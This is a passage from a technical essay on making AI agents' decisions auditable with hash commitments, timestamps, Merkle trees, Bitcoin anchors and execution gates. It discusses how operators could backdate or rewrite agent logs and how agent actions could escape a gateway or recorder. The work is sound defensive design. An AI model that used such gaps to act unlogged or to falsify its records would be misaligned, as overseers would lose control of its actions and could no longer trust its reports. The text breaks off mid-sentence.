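The full function is harder still to attack. If two blocks' lists of 64 words matched at any 16 consecutive positions, the formula would make all the other words match too, and the blocks would be identical. Two different blocks must therefore differ somewhere in W[48] to W[63]. The 35-step attack has no differences after W[22]. An attack on all 64 steps has to handle differences until at least W[48], 26 steps later, long after the attacker has used up the 16 words they can choose freely.

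None of this proves that SHA-256 will last. The collision record advanced by seven steps in 2026 after twelve years without change, partly because of better search software. AI may speed this up further. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two attacks found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, one on the HAWK signature scheme and one on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Unreviewed claims to have broken full SHA-256, such as the 2019 company press release on SoylentNews and OffSeq's *First verified SHA-256 second-preimage collision*, deserve no weight unless independent cryptographers confirm them.

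### Twelve winners of one election

Commitments made with MD5, an older hash function with 128-bit digests, can be faked because MD5 collisions are now easy to compute. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger announced that they had predicted the winner of the 2008 US presidential election, and published the MD5 digest of a PDF containing their prediction as a commitment. They had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to make 12 PDFs with the same digest, each naming a different winner.

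Chosen-prefix collisions made it possible to give 12 different predictions the same MD5 digest. The attacker starts with two different texts and computes extra blocks for each that bring MD5 to the same internal state. The digests then stay equal as long as the same ending is added to both. Each collision merges two documents, or two groups of documents, so 11 collisions are enough for 12 predictions. The extra blocks look like random bytes, but a PDF can hold them where a reader won't see them.

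If SHA-256 became this weak, a strict record format would give Alder's record some protection. A 32-byte nonce is half a SHA-256 block, which is too small for such an attack, and random bytes would stand out in a paragraph about slow leaks. The claim file is more exposed because Alder's record contains only a digest of the plumber's report. If the report is a PDF that Alder can prepare itself, Alder could make two versions with the same digest and swap them later without changing the record.

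Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's inner function in 1996, and Xiaoyun Wang's team published collisions for the whole function in 2004. Finding a second preimage, which is a different text with the same digest as a given text, is still impractical. The preimage attack that Guo and colleagues improved for full MD5 remains theoretical, so nobody is known to be able to find a second text for an MD5 digest that an honest person published in 1995.

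### Committing first and writing later

Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger had to write all 12 predictions before they published the digest. In 2006 John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno described a "herding" attack that lets the attacker publish a digest first and write the text after the event. For a hash function with n-bit digests, Birch would do the following:

1. Pick 2^k different internal states and find blocks that make them collide in pairs. Repeat this with the results until every path leads to one final state. This costs about 2^(n/2 + k/2 + 2).
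2. Publish the digest that follows from the final state, after fixing the total length of the future text.
3. Wait for the complaint and write whatever record now looks best.
4. Try different linking blocks after the record until one leads to any of the 2^k starting states. This takes about 2^(n−k) attempts.
5. Add the linking block and the blocks along the path from that state. The record now has the published digest.

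A larger tree takes more work to build but makes the linking easier. The two stages take equal work when n/2 + k/2 + 2 = n − k, which gives k = (n − 4)/3. For n = 256, k is 84 and each stage takes about 2¹⁷² hash computations, for a total of about 2¹⁷³. At the Bitcoin network's speed, the attack would take about 2 × 10²³ years. The starting states alone would fill some 600 trillion one-terabyte disks. Later work estimated that building the tree takes slightly more computation.

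An operator that can predict the likely disputes would need much less work to find an ordinary collision, which takes about 2¹²⁸ hash computations, than to use herding. Herding matters more as a warning about weakened hash functions, because easier collisions mean less work to build the tree, though not to link a record to it. With k = 84, herding would also leave 85 blocks, or 5,440 bytes, of apparent nonsense at the end of Birch's record, which Birch would have to explain and a strict parser would reject.

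### Shortened digests

Log viewers often show only the first few characters of a digest, and a designer may be tempted to store only those characters too. Storing so few is much more dangerous than any attack on SHA-256 itself, because finding a collision in an n-bit digest takes about 2^(n/2) attempts no matter how good the hash function is.

If the digest is shortened to 16 hexadecimal characters (64 bits), Birch needs about 2³², or 4.3 billion, attempts to find a collision. One processor core computing ten million hashes a second can do that in about seven minutes. A customer trying to match Alder's existing 64-bit digest would still need about 2⁶⁴ attempts, so shortening the digest mainly helps the operator.

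Even a hash shortened to 128 bits is too short, because a thousand graphics cards, each computing ten billion hashes a second, could compute the 2⁶⁴ hashes needed to find a collision in about three weeks. A system can display a short version for convenience, but the outside party has to timestamp all 256 bits, and the verifier has to compare all of them.

### Quantum computers

Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, would let a quantum computer find a preimage or second preimage of a 256-bit digest in about 2¹²⁸ evaluations of the hash function. These have to run one after another, so even at a very optimistic billion per second they would take about 10²² years. Using 100 machines would make the search only ten times faster. In 2016 Matthew Amy and colleagues estimated that attacking SHA-256 this way would take about 2¹⁶⁶ logical-qubit-cycles, including error correction. A logical-qubit-cycle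 is one error-corrected qubit running for one tick of the clock.

Estimates of how hard it is to find a collision depend heavily on memory. Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp found a quantum algorithm that needs about 2^(n/3) evaluations for an n-bit hash, or 2⁸⁵ for SHA-256. People often cite this number as the quantum security of the hash, but the algorithm must also store about 2⁸⁵ digests in memory that a quantum computer can read in superposition (many addresses at once). Nobody has built such a memory at any useful size. Daniel Bernstein argued in 2009 that anyone with that much hardware would find collisions faster by using it as ordinary parallel processors.

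A 2017 algorithm by André Chailloux, María Naya-Plasencia and André Schrottenloher avoids the large quantum memory. It takes about 2^(2n/5) time and 2^(n/5) ordinary memory, which for SHA-256 means about 2¹⁰² operations and 2⁵¹ stored values. In theory that is a substantial reduction from 2¹²⁸ operations, but the algorithm would have to run on a slow, error-corrected quantum computer. The signatures on timestamp tokens are a more urgent problem, because Shor's algorithm would break the common types outright on a far smaller machine.

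### Moving old records to a new hash

Suppose somebody publishes a practical SHA-256 collision in 2040. A digest that Alder timestamped in 2026 would still bind it to the original text. Alder could exploit a collision only if it had prepared both texts in 2026, when nobody is known to have had the means. Replacing the text in 2040 would require a second preimage, which is a different text with the same digest. The verifier must still trust the 2026 date and assume that Alder had no secret attack at the time.

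Alder can also protect the record against a later second-preimage attack. While SHA-256 still resists such attacks, say in 2035, Alder uses a newer hash function to hash the original record, the nonce and the old timestamp token together, and gets a timestamp for the result. In 2050, a verifier can use the new timestamp to confirm that this text existed in 2035. Nobody at that time could find a substitute text for an old digest, so it must be the text that Alder hashed in 2026.

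The renewal has to cover the text itself. If Alder hashes only the old digest, it proves only that the digest is old, and a later attacker could still find another text with the same digest. Under *Evidence Record Syntax*, an internet standard from 2007, an archive can timestamp the old timestamp when only the timestamp's signature is weakening, but it has to hash the documents again when the hash function is weakening.

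Only someone who holds the text and nonce can renew a record. That is normally the operator, who has little reason to renew an embarrassing one. A safer design computes two digests at the start, for example with SHA-256 and SHA3-256, and timestamps both. A cheat would then need two texts that collide under both functions. The second digest adds 32 bytes per record.

Organisations tend to put off changing hash functions. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, still relies largely on SHA-1, although chosen-prefix collisions for SHA-1 are practical. *Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection* (Reis, 2026) describes how Git servers can compensate by checking incoming files for signs of a manufactured collision. The existing library that Reis tested ran at 29% of the speed of plain SHA-1, and Reis's replacement reaches 68 to 81%.

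Records anchored in Bitcoin also depend on how Bitcoin would handle a failure of its hash function. Its pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, suggested in 2010 that users could agree on the last trustworthy state of the blockchain and continue from there with a new hash function. Christopher Smith, head of the company Quantus, says in COINTURK's *Uzmanlar, Bitcoin’in SHA256 güvenliği için hazırlık çağrısı yapıyor* that no established process exists for reaching that agreement. Bitcoin handles about five transactions a second, so discarding one hour of history would remove about 18,000. If one of those transactions contained Alder's digest, Alder would lose its evidence of the date even though its hash still matched, unless it also had a timestamp from somewhere else.

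## Proving that the commitment came before the action

SHA-256 prevents Birch from opening an old digest to a new text, but Birch can hash a new text whenever it likes. Suppose its denial reached the customer at 10:02 on 3 March, and in May Birch wants to show that the slow leak was the reason all along. Substitution then fails as follows:

1. Birch writes the paragraph about slow leaks, adds a nonce and hashes the record. This gives a new digest.
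2. Birch needs a timestamp token (an outside authority's signed statement that the digest existed at a stated time) from before 10:02 on 3 March. No such token exists, because nobody had the digest in March.
3. An honest authority will stamp the digest now, but with a date in May, which the verifier can see is later than the denial.
4. Birch may hold a token from the right minute for some other record. To use it, Birch has to make the new record hash to the old digest, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

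Birch can still try to get a token with a false date, or claim that the denial went out later than it did. The verifier therefore needs a clock outside Birch's control to date the commitment, and evidence from someone else of when the denial went out.

The verifier needs to know the latest time the commitment could have been made and the earliest time the action could have happened. If the digest existed by 10:01 and the denial took effect no earlier than 10:02, the commitment came first. A timestamp on Birch's own record of the denial doesn't help, because it proves only that the record existed by a certain time, and the denial may have gone out days before. The customer's mail server can show when the letter arrived, and a stock exchange logs when an order arrives. But if an agent deletes a file on Birch's server, Birch may have the only evidence of when that happened, and it can date the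 deletion later than any token it holds.

Alder can sometimes avoid comparing clocks by printing the digest in the denial letter. Alder must have computed the digest before it finished the letter, and the customer holds the commitment. This works only for actions that have a recipient and room to include the digest, and a third party still has to believe that the letter is genuine.

### Signed tokens

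Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, defined the most common token format, usually known as RFC 3161. Alder sends the authority a digest and gets back a signed reply. The authority checks the hash function and the digest's length, and it doesn't name Alder in the token. The main fields are:

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
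| messageImprint | The digest and the name of the hash function | The verifier compares it with the commitment |
| genTime | When the authority made the token, in universal time | The verifier compares it with the time of the action |
| accuracy (optional) | How far genTime may be off | Added to genTime, it gives the latest possible time |
| ordering | Whether genTime alone puts this authority's tokens in order | The verifier can order tokens that are very close together |
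| serialNumber | A number that the authority never reuses | An investigator can look for the token in the authority's records |
| policy | The rules under which the authority works | The verifier judges whether those rules are strict enough |
| nonce (optional) | A random number copied from the request | Alder detects an old reply that somebody has sent again |

This nonce isn't the secret one in Alder's record.

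Suppose a trading agent gets a token for its commitment at 10:00:00.2, and the exchange gets one for the agent's order at 10:00:00.9. If each time is accurate to within half a second, the verifier can't tell which came first. Adams and colleagues allow two tokens to be ordered only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, which is one second here. With an accuracy of a tenth of a second, the 0.7-second difference would be enough. Two tokens from the same authority don't need this gap if the authority sets the ordering field to true.

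Alder's software should check the token before the agent acts. It has to verify the signature, the digest, the hash function, the time or nonce, and the status of the authority's certificate. If it skips these checks, Alder may not discover until a lawsuit that its stored tokens are useless.

Some agent software already requests timestamp tokens. Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes an open-source toolkit that signs each agent action, attaches an RFC 3161 timestamp and links the entries in a hash chain. When the toolkit can't reach its server, it signs actions locally and sends them later. If an action gets its outside timestamp only after it is sent, the token can't show that the record existed before the action.

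### Linked timestamps

A signature doesn't prevent an authority from lying about the time. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed two ways to make such lies difficult.

In the first, each certificate contains information from the one before. For the nth request, which carries the digest yₙ, the service signs

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ; Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

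Here t is the time, ID identifies the client and H is a hash function. If Alder makes request 500, its certificate contains the digest from request 499, and the certificate for request 501 will contain Alder's digest. The service also tells Alder who made request 501, so the customer's lawyer can ask that client for its certificate, then the next client, and so on.

Suppose Birch bribes the service in May to insert a digest between requests 499 and 500. Certificate 500 would have to contain Birch's digest, but Alder has held that certificate since March. The service can't prepare certificates for a future date either, because it doesn't know which digests will arrive just before that date.

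The remaining attack is to invent a whole chain of clients that is longer than any lawyer will check. Publishing digests from the chain makes this much harder. In 1995, Surety, the company Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing a digest every week in the classified section of the *New York Times*. Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* states that the security of the later scheme depends on one-way hash functions and on certain digests remaining reliably available.

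Linking shows only that a request came after the previous one and before the next. If requests arrive once an hour and the verifier distrusts the service's clock, the verifier can be certain of their order but may be unable to place a request more precisely than within a two-hour window.

The second proposal needs no central service. A fixed program turns the digest into a list of k other users, who must all sign the digest and the time. If a fraction ε of users would sign a false time, a cheat has to try about (1/ε)ᵏ digests to get a list of only accomplices. With half the users dishonest and k = 80, that is 2⁸⁰ attempts. Haber and Stornetta note that even 90% dishonest users wouldn't make k prohibitively large, but forcing a cheat to make 2⁸⁰ attempts would then take about 530 signatures, which is a lot to collect before denying a claim. They also expected a cheat to struggle to find a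 plausible document whose digest produces such a list. A commitment loses this extra protection, because Birch can keep the text and change the nonce.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash-chained log links Alder's own records in the same way. A token for entry 500 also dates entries 1 to 499, because the digest of entry 500 depends on them.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested such a chain in a logging system that records agents' actions but deliberately omits their reasoning. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at every position except the last event, because no later event held a digest that would stop matching. They also recorded a second, internally consistent version of the log. The chain alone never exposed this version, but comparing it with digests on a blockchain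 always did. This last test is closest to Birch's position, since Birch can rebuild its entire log. The results follow from how hash chains work, so they mostly confirm that the code works as intended.

A long chain is awkward to open. If a million entries follow Alder's and only the last one has a token, the verifier needs about a million 32-byte digests, or 32 megabytes, to get from one to the other. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens this. For four records with digests h₁ to h₄, Alder computes

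- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

and gets a token for the root. To prove that record 3 was in the tree, Alder discloses the record, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the record to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the root. This is an inclusion proof.

Each further level of the hash tree doubles the number of records and adds one digest to the proof. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so proving one decision among a million takes 20 digests of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Proving one among a billion would take 30 digests. The verifier also needs the record's position, to know which digest goes on the left at each step. With 20 levels, the verifier computes 21 short hashes.

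Alder can open one decision this way without revealing the others, as CPAP also envisages. The proof includes the neighbouring record's digest, so the records still need nonces. A tree must also label records and inner nodes differently, or somebody could present two joined digests as a record. The tree in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system repeats the last digest when the number of records isn't a power of two. A log of three records therefore has the same root as a log of four in which the third appears twice, although the sequence numbers inside the records would reveal the repetition.

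### OpenTimestamps and Bitcoin

A Merkle tree lets thousands of strangers share one Bitcoin transaction. In 2016 the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd released OpenTimestamps, a free system that works like this:

1. Alder's software adds random bytes to the digest, hashes it again and sends the result to an aggregation server.
2. The server builds a Merkle tree from everything that arrives within one second and sends the root to a calendar server.
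3. The calendar promises to get the root into Bitcoin. Alder receives this promise after about a second.
4. The calendar combines the roots it has collected and puts the result in a Bitcoin transaction.
5. A miner includes the transaction in a block. The block's 80-byte header contains a time and the root of a Merkle tree of all the block's transactions.
6. Alder downloads the rest of the proof and stores it.

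The verifier recomputes the hashes from Alder's record up to the block header and reads the time there. A calendar can't fake the result, because the verifier checks it against Bitcoin. But if the calendar shuts down before step 6, Alder may have only the calendar's promise. For this reason the software used two calendars by default in 2016, and OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* now lists four.

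Confirmation can be expected to take several hours, according to the documentation for Auto Archiver, a tool for preserving web pages. Bitcoin averages one block every ten minutes, with no block at all for half an hour about 5% of the time, but much of the delay comes from the calendars, which batch digests to reduce fees. According to Eternity Wall's *OpenTimestamps performances* (2017), a calendar is meant to spend roughly a fixed amount a day, however many files people submit. Higher fees should therefore mean fewer transactions and longer waits.

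The time in a block header is also loose. Other Bitcoin computers reject a block if its time is more than two hours ahead of their clocks, or no later than the median of the previous 11 blocks. Within those limits, the miner chooses. Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, suggested a cautious reading in which the verifier takes the latest time in the N blocks starting with the one that contains the digest, and adds two hours for clock errors:

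T = max(header times of the N blocks) + 2 hours

The result is too early only if dishonest miners found all N blocks, which has probability q^N if they have a share q of the computing power. For q = 1/2, seven blocks give about 99% confidence and ten give 99.9%. Another developer, Tom Harding, objected that dishonest miners could secretly build a competing chain, which would make the method hopeless at q = 1/2. Todd conceded that his figures assume that miners won't give up income to fake a timestamp. He added that a verifier whose software follows the chain with the most work would ignore a competing chain with less work.

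Suppose Alder commits at 10:00, the digest enters a block at 12:30, and the latest time in the seven blocks is 13:35. The verifier can safely conclude that the record existed by 15:35. That is enough for a complaint in May, but it doesn't prove that the record existed before a denial at 10:01.

Timestamping the trade or the denial in Bitcoin, as well as the commitment, wouldn't prove which came first. Both digests may end up in the same block, and Todd points out that an earlier timestamp can enter the blockchain after a later one. A trading agent has a better option if it commits and trades on the same blockchain, because the blockchain orders its own transactions. Brömme warns that this order may depend on fees, batching and delays rather than on the order in which agents acted. The agent therefore has to wait for the blockchain to confirm the commitment before it sends the trade.

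### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public, append-only list organised as a Merkle tree. Web browsers use such logs to help detect falsely issued website certificates. The log's operator regularly signs the current root, and anyone can request an inclusion proof. A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order.

*Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), an IETF draft without the status of a standard, points out that when a log records its own registration times, its operator can delay an entry, backdate it, or show different versions of the log to different auditors. The draft proposes also anchoring each digest in Bitcoin, which would prove that the entry existed no later than a certain block.

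Saved roots also limit backdating. If the customer's lawyer kept a signed root from 4 March, Birch can't add an entry to that day's tree in May. This only works if somebody kept the root and knows that everyone else saw the same one. Some logs therefore use witnesses, outside parties who check and countersign each root.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Ready after | Precision | Whom the verifier trusts for the date |
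|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own hash chain | Immediately | None that outsiders can check | The operator |
| RFC 3161 token | One exchange of messages, usually under a second | The stated accuracy, often a second or better | The authority |
| Linked timestamps | The next request | The gap between requests | Neighbouring clients, or whoever publishes the digests |
| OpenTimestamps, unconfirmed | About a second | None that outsiders can check | The calendar |
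| OpenTimestamps, confirmed | Several hours | Usually two or three hours | Most of Bitcoin's mining power |
| Transparency log | Seconds to a day, depending on the log | The log's own clock | The log's operator and whoever saved old roots |

When a commitment and a trade happen a few seconds apart on different systems, only the signed token is fast and precise enough to show which came first, and it requires trust in one organisation. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is the only method in their comparison that doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. This seems overstated. Alder's customer can decide in May that a well-known authority is credible without having agreed to anything in March. Verifiers using Bindschaedler and colleagues' own system also have to learn from the operator which blockchain contract and account hold the real record.

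### The gap between anchors

Many designs save money by anchoring a log periodically. Suppose Birch anchors its log every hour, at 10:00 and 11:00:

- 10:01: the agent commits to a record with the reason "customer has claimed too often".
- 10:02: the agent denies the claim.
- 10:40: the customer phones and threatens to sue.
- 10:45: Birch replaces the reason with the slow leak, rewrites the entries for the commitment and the denial, and recomputes the rest of the chain.
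- 11:00: Birch anchors the new version.

In May every digest matches. The log gives 10:01 for the commitment, but the anchor proves only that the entry existed by 11:00. The customer's mail server shows that the denial arrived at 10:02, so a verifier should conclude that Birch hasn't shown which came first, though a careless one will see a valid anchor and accept the log's own times. If nobody outside Birch knows when the action happened, Birch can also record its time as 11:01, and even a careful verifier will accept the false order.

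An hour between anchors matters more the sooner the operator learns that a record is awkward. Haber and Stornetta observed that a company which timestamps everything routinely can't yet know which documents it will later want to change, so they thought stamping a log at the end of each day would be enough for many businesses. Most insurance complaints arrive weeks later, so hourly anchors would stop most rewriting at Birch. A trading firm may know within minutes that a trade has lost money, in time to rewrite the record before the next anchor.

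Shorter gaps between anchors cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation needed for each anchor and projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 events at one event per second. On a layer-2 network, a cheaper blockchain that settles its results on Ethereum, a gap of 10 seconds would cost about $23, and one of 17 minutes about 23 cents. On Ethereum itself, the same gaps would cost about $69,000 and $690. These figures assume particular fees and exchange rates, and the gaps don't include the time until the blockchain confirms an anchor.

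Their system also spaces anchors by number of events rather than by time. With an anchor every 100 events, an agent that logs one event an hour would go more than four days between anchors. They acknowledge that an operator could delay anchors on purpose, and that the agent keeps running without anchors when the blockchain is unavailable.

Even a ten-second gap leaves room for an agent to act before the anchor exists. Alder can close it by making the agent wait:

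1. Write the complete record and hash it.
2. Send the digest to a timestamp authority.
3. Wait for the token and check it. If no token arrives, don't act.
4. Include the token, or its digest, in the letter or order.
5. Act through somebody who keeps an independent record of the time, such as a mail provider or an exchange.
6. Add the record, the token and the evidence of the action to the log, and anchor the log in Bitcoin later.

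An outside party has already fixed the digest by step 3, so a log rewritten afterwards won't match it. Step 4 also establishes the earliest time the action could have happened. Nobody can predict the authority's signature, so a letter that contains it must have been written after the token was issued. This procedure delays each decision, usually by less than a second, and the agent stops working when it can't reach the authority.

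### Showing that a record is recent

A timestamp proves only that the record existed by a certain time, so Alder may have written it that minute or a year earlier. To prove that the record is no older than a given date, Alder has to include something in it that nobody could have known before that date.

A random beacon provides such values. The League of Entropy, a group of organisations, runs one named drand, which publishes a signed random value every three seconds. nocherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification* explains that each value has a round number corresponding to a fixed time. Round 26,576,212, for example, came out at 10:00:00 universal time on 3 March 2026. If Alder's record contains that round's value, and a token dated 10:00:02 is accurate to one second, Alder must have hashed the record between 10:00:00 and 10:00:03.

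This stops an operator from stockpiling stamped records in January for use in March. The input digest has a similar effect, because Alder couldn't have hashed the plumber's report before the plumber wrote it. But neither method shows when the reasoning was written. Birch could take a paragraph it wrote last year and hash it together with the newest random value. According to Haber and Stornetta, timestamping rules out both backdating and forward-dating only if it is part of creating the document. Their example was a telephone switch that needs information from the previous call before it can connect the next one.

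A beacon value can also show the earliest time an action could have happened if the value is part of the action itself, such as a field in an order. Adding the value to a log entry about a deleted file shows only that somebody wrote the entry after the value was published, and the file may have been deleted days earlier.

The nocherry specification overstates how well its randomness beacon, drand, prevents backdating. Its servers sign a receipt containing the time and the current drand value, which the specification says limits backdating to about three seconds. However, old drand values remain public, so a dishonest server can look up the value for 10:00 on 3 March and put it in a receipt that it signs in May. The value proves only that the server made the receipt after 10:00 on 3 March. The specification also uses later drand values to decide which records the committer has to reveal, so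 backdating would let a dishonest committer choose a date for which the draw does not select the records they want to hide.

### When an authority backdates

A dishonest employee of a timestamp authority, or a thief who has its signing key, can produce a token for any date on which the key was valid. If the authority discovers the theft, it has to revoke the key's certificate. Adams and colleagues state that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, so Alder's genuine token no longer works as proof. An archive of every token the authority issued may help to distinguish genuine tokens from forged ones.

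Genuine tokens can also become invalid through a clerical mistake. If an authority retires a key that nobody has stolen but leaves the reason out of the revocation notice, verifiers have to treat all tokens signed with that key as invalid. Giving the reason would have kept the older tokens valid.

Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities. If the verifier requires both tokens to be valid, backdating takes two dishonest authorities, but a failure at either one stops Alder's agent. nocherry's software instead submits each commitment to every known server, and the commitment counts if any one of them records it. That protects against a server being down or its operator refusing to cooperate, but it makes backdating easier, because Birch can pick the server with the least honest operator.

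Asking three timestamp authorities and requiring two valid tokens is a reasonable compromise. Alder can keep working if one authority is down, and Birch needs two accomplices to backdate a commitment. The verifier should use the later of the two times, so that one false date isn't enough.

Anchoring the token itself in Bitcoin adds protection at almost no cost. Suppose Alder's token is dated 10:00 on 3 March, and an OpenTimestamps proof shows that the token existed by that evening. A thief who steals the authority's key in May can still create a token dated 10:00 on 3 March, but can't get it into a block from that day. If verifiers require an anchor from the same day, anyone backdating a token must do it within hours of the decision, when Birch's customer has probably not yet complained.

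## Tying the commitment to the action taken

Suppose Alder's agent approves a small claim, commits to "pay $100", gets a timestamp token, and then pays $1,000. The record still opens correctly and has the right date, because neither the hash nor the token covers what the payment system did. The agent could also pay without committing to anything.

An auditor can catch a wrong payment amount later by comparing the record with the bank statement. An execution gate can catch it before the money is sent, because it only allows actions that match a valid prior record.

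### The execution gate

For the $100 payment, the gate would work like this:

1. It receives the proposed action exactly as the payment system will get it, with the payee, amount and currency. The agent also sends the committed record, its nonce and the timestamp token.
2. It puts the action into canonical form and computes its digest.
3. It recomputes the commitment from the record and nonce, checks the token, and compares the action's digest with the one in the record. A payment of $1,000 has a different digest, so the gate refuses it.
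4. It marks the commitment as used and sends the payment. Checking and marking have to be a single indivisible step, or two copies of the request arriving together could both pass.
5. It records the bank's confirmation or error next to the commitment and timestamps the result.

This works only if the record specifies the action completely. If Alder's agent commits to "approve the claim", the gate has no amount to compare. I suggested earlier that Alder print the commitment's digest in the denial letter, but if the record also contains the letter's digest, each digest depends on the other. Alder can hash the letter with the space for the commitment's digest left blank, then have the gate fill it in.

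If the connection drops after the gate sends the payment in step 5, the gate has no record of whether the bank paid, and trying again could pay the customer twice. *When AI Agents Commit* avoids this problem for database changes by writing the change and its receipt in one transaction, so either both are saved or neither is. An agent that receives no reply marks the outcome as unknown and looks for the receipt under the decision's identifier. For bank payments, Alder needs a payment identifier that the bank will honour only once.

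A gate protects Alder from its own agent, but it protects Birch's customer much less, because Birch runs the gate and can switch it off. The customer needs evidence from someone other than Birch, such as a bank statement showing a $1,000 payment with the commitment's digest in the payment reference. When Birch opens that commitment, anyone can see that the committed amount was $100.

### Proof of Execution

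Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, work out a gate in much more detail. They describe a run of an agent as three objects, (C, T, R):

- C is the contract, a file that states whom the agent acts for, what it may do, which policy applies and for how long. It isn't a legal contract.
- T is the event stream, a hash chain in which each event is signed and names the events that led to it.
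- R is the replay context, which holds what somebody would need to run the process again: the model and policy versions, tool descriptions, random seeds and captured inputs.

Four components share the work. A planner, usually a language model, proposes actions, and the design doesn't trust it. A Gateway approves or refuses each one and signs its decision. An Effector carries out approved actions, and a Recorder signs the events and puts them in order. Afterwards a validator accepts the run only if the data are well formed and five checks pass:

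| Check | What has to be true | How it could fail at Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Valid start | A signed approval opens the run, under a contract that is in date and not revoked | The agent starts on a claim after its contract has expired |
| Permitted action | Each action with an effect has an earlier signed approval whose scope covers it | An agent that may only pay claims changes a customer's address |
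| No effect after refusal | Nothing that follows from a refusal changes anything | The Gateway refuses a payment and the agent queues it anyway |
| Unbroken history | Each event has a valid signature and the previous event's digest | Somebody deletes the refusal |
| Matching context | Each event's digest of its context agrees with R | Somebody swaps the plumber's report in the replay context |

The check on permitted actions can miss the $1,000 payment because it tests whether the approved scope covers the event's "capability", a name such as brokerage.place_order. Events also contain digests of their inputs and of the resulting change, but none of the five checks compares these with the request that the Gateway approved. Unless Alder includes the amount in the capability, an approval to pay $100 also covers a payment of $1,000.

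#### Recording the event before the effect

The rule most relevant to commitments concerns order. For every lasting effect m there has to be an event e such that

Seal(e) < Commit(m)

The Recorder must sign the event before the effect becomes permanent. At Alder, the Effector would send the event to the Recorder, wait for a signed acknowledgement, and only then pay. If the system crashes between the acknowledgement and the payment, the log will show a payment that never happened, and an auditor can confirm this from the bank statement. If the Effector paid first, a crash could leave an unrecorded payment that an auditor might never know to look for.

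Rhodes and Kang call the assumption that this holds for every effect "trace completeness". The validator can't test it, because it only has the events that reached the stream. They show instead that it follows from four conditions:

1. Only the Effector's credentials can make lasting changes within a declared boundary.
2. The Effector always waits for the Recorder's acknowledgement first.
3. No other credentials can make such changes.
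4. Nobody has compromised the Recorder's signing key.

This lets Alder investigate who holds a password to the payment system, instead of relying on a vague promise to log everything. If a manager has an administrator login, or an old script still has a key, payments can bypass the log. Likewise, if the declared boundary covers the payment system but not the post room, a manager can still post a denial that never enters the stream.

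#### What the theorem covers

The soundness theorem limits the chance that an efficient attacker gets the validator to accept a run that breaks one of five guarantees: that every action was authorised, stayed within its scope, had no effect if refused, and is truthfully recorded and replayable. Written out in words, the bound is

P(cheat) ≤ q₁ · P(forge a Gateway signature) + q₂ · P(forge a Recorder signature) + q₃² · P(find a hash collision) + ε_trace + ε_inputs + ε_clock

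Here q₁ and q₂ count the signed decisions, and q₃ counts the digests. The three ε terms are the chances that an effect escapes the log, that the agent used an input nobody declared, and that the Recorder's clock runs backwards. With good cryptography, only these three terms matter. If there is a 1% chance that somebody has a spare password to the payment system, the bound can't fall below 1%, however strong the hash function is.

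Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that the proof is essentially a union bound, which adds up the chances of each thing that could go wrong. I think the proof is mainly useful for showing what Alder gets from cryptography and what it gets from managing passwords properly.

The theorem also assumes that the Gateway's and Recorder's keys are safe. Birch holds both, so it can rebuild the stream just as it can rebuild its own log. To convince an outsider, Birch would need an independent timestamp on the event before the Effector acts. Rhodes and Kang don't require that timestamp, and they don't require the planner to commit to its reasons. A harmful action also passes every check if the contract permits it.

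#### The measurements

Rhodes and Kang ran a prototype on one desktop-class machine, with 1,000 trials of each workload:

| Workload | Without the checks | With the checks | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five steps in sequence | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| 50 parallel actions | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The added time is about 2.7 ms for a single action and hardly changes for the batch, so the percentage falls mainly because the batch itself takes longer. For an agent that spends several seconds calling a language model, either figure is negligible. But both authors work at AlphaBitCore, the company behind the design, and their single-machine test had no network delays between the Gateway, Effector and Recorder. Waiting for an outside timestamp could take longer than everything they measured.

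They also simulated attackers who bypassed the Gateway or altered the log, with 10,000 trials of each kind, and the validator rejected every one. They rightly say that this confirms that the mechanism works but not that it is secure, since an altered event breaks the hash chain by construction. A typical log of eight events compresses to about 1.1 KB. They say in one place that captured inputs make up most of this and in another that the figure excludes them. The second statement seems right, because they add that inputs for an agent with a long context could take 10 to 100 times as much space.

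### Checking what the agent claims

The Gateway in Proof of Execution ignores the agent's explanation. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the agent must submit an explanation in a form that software can check. It writes a short summary and fills in typed fields for the purpose, the tool, the policy rules it relies on, the expected effect, the risk, its uncertainty, and any untrusted documents it used. A server compares the fields with facts it holds independently of the model.

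Each comparison gives a match, a hard contradiction, a soft problem such as high uncertainty, or "unknown" if the server lacks the fact. The system denies the action if any comparison gives a hard contradiction. Otherwise, it sends the action to review if there is a soft problem, an unknown fact or a high-risk tool. The system then applies the strictest result from this check, the ordinary permission check and the controls on the action's effect, so a good explanation can never allow an action that other rules forbid.

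For amounts, the rule is

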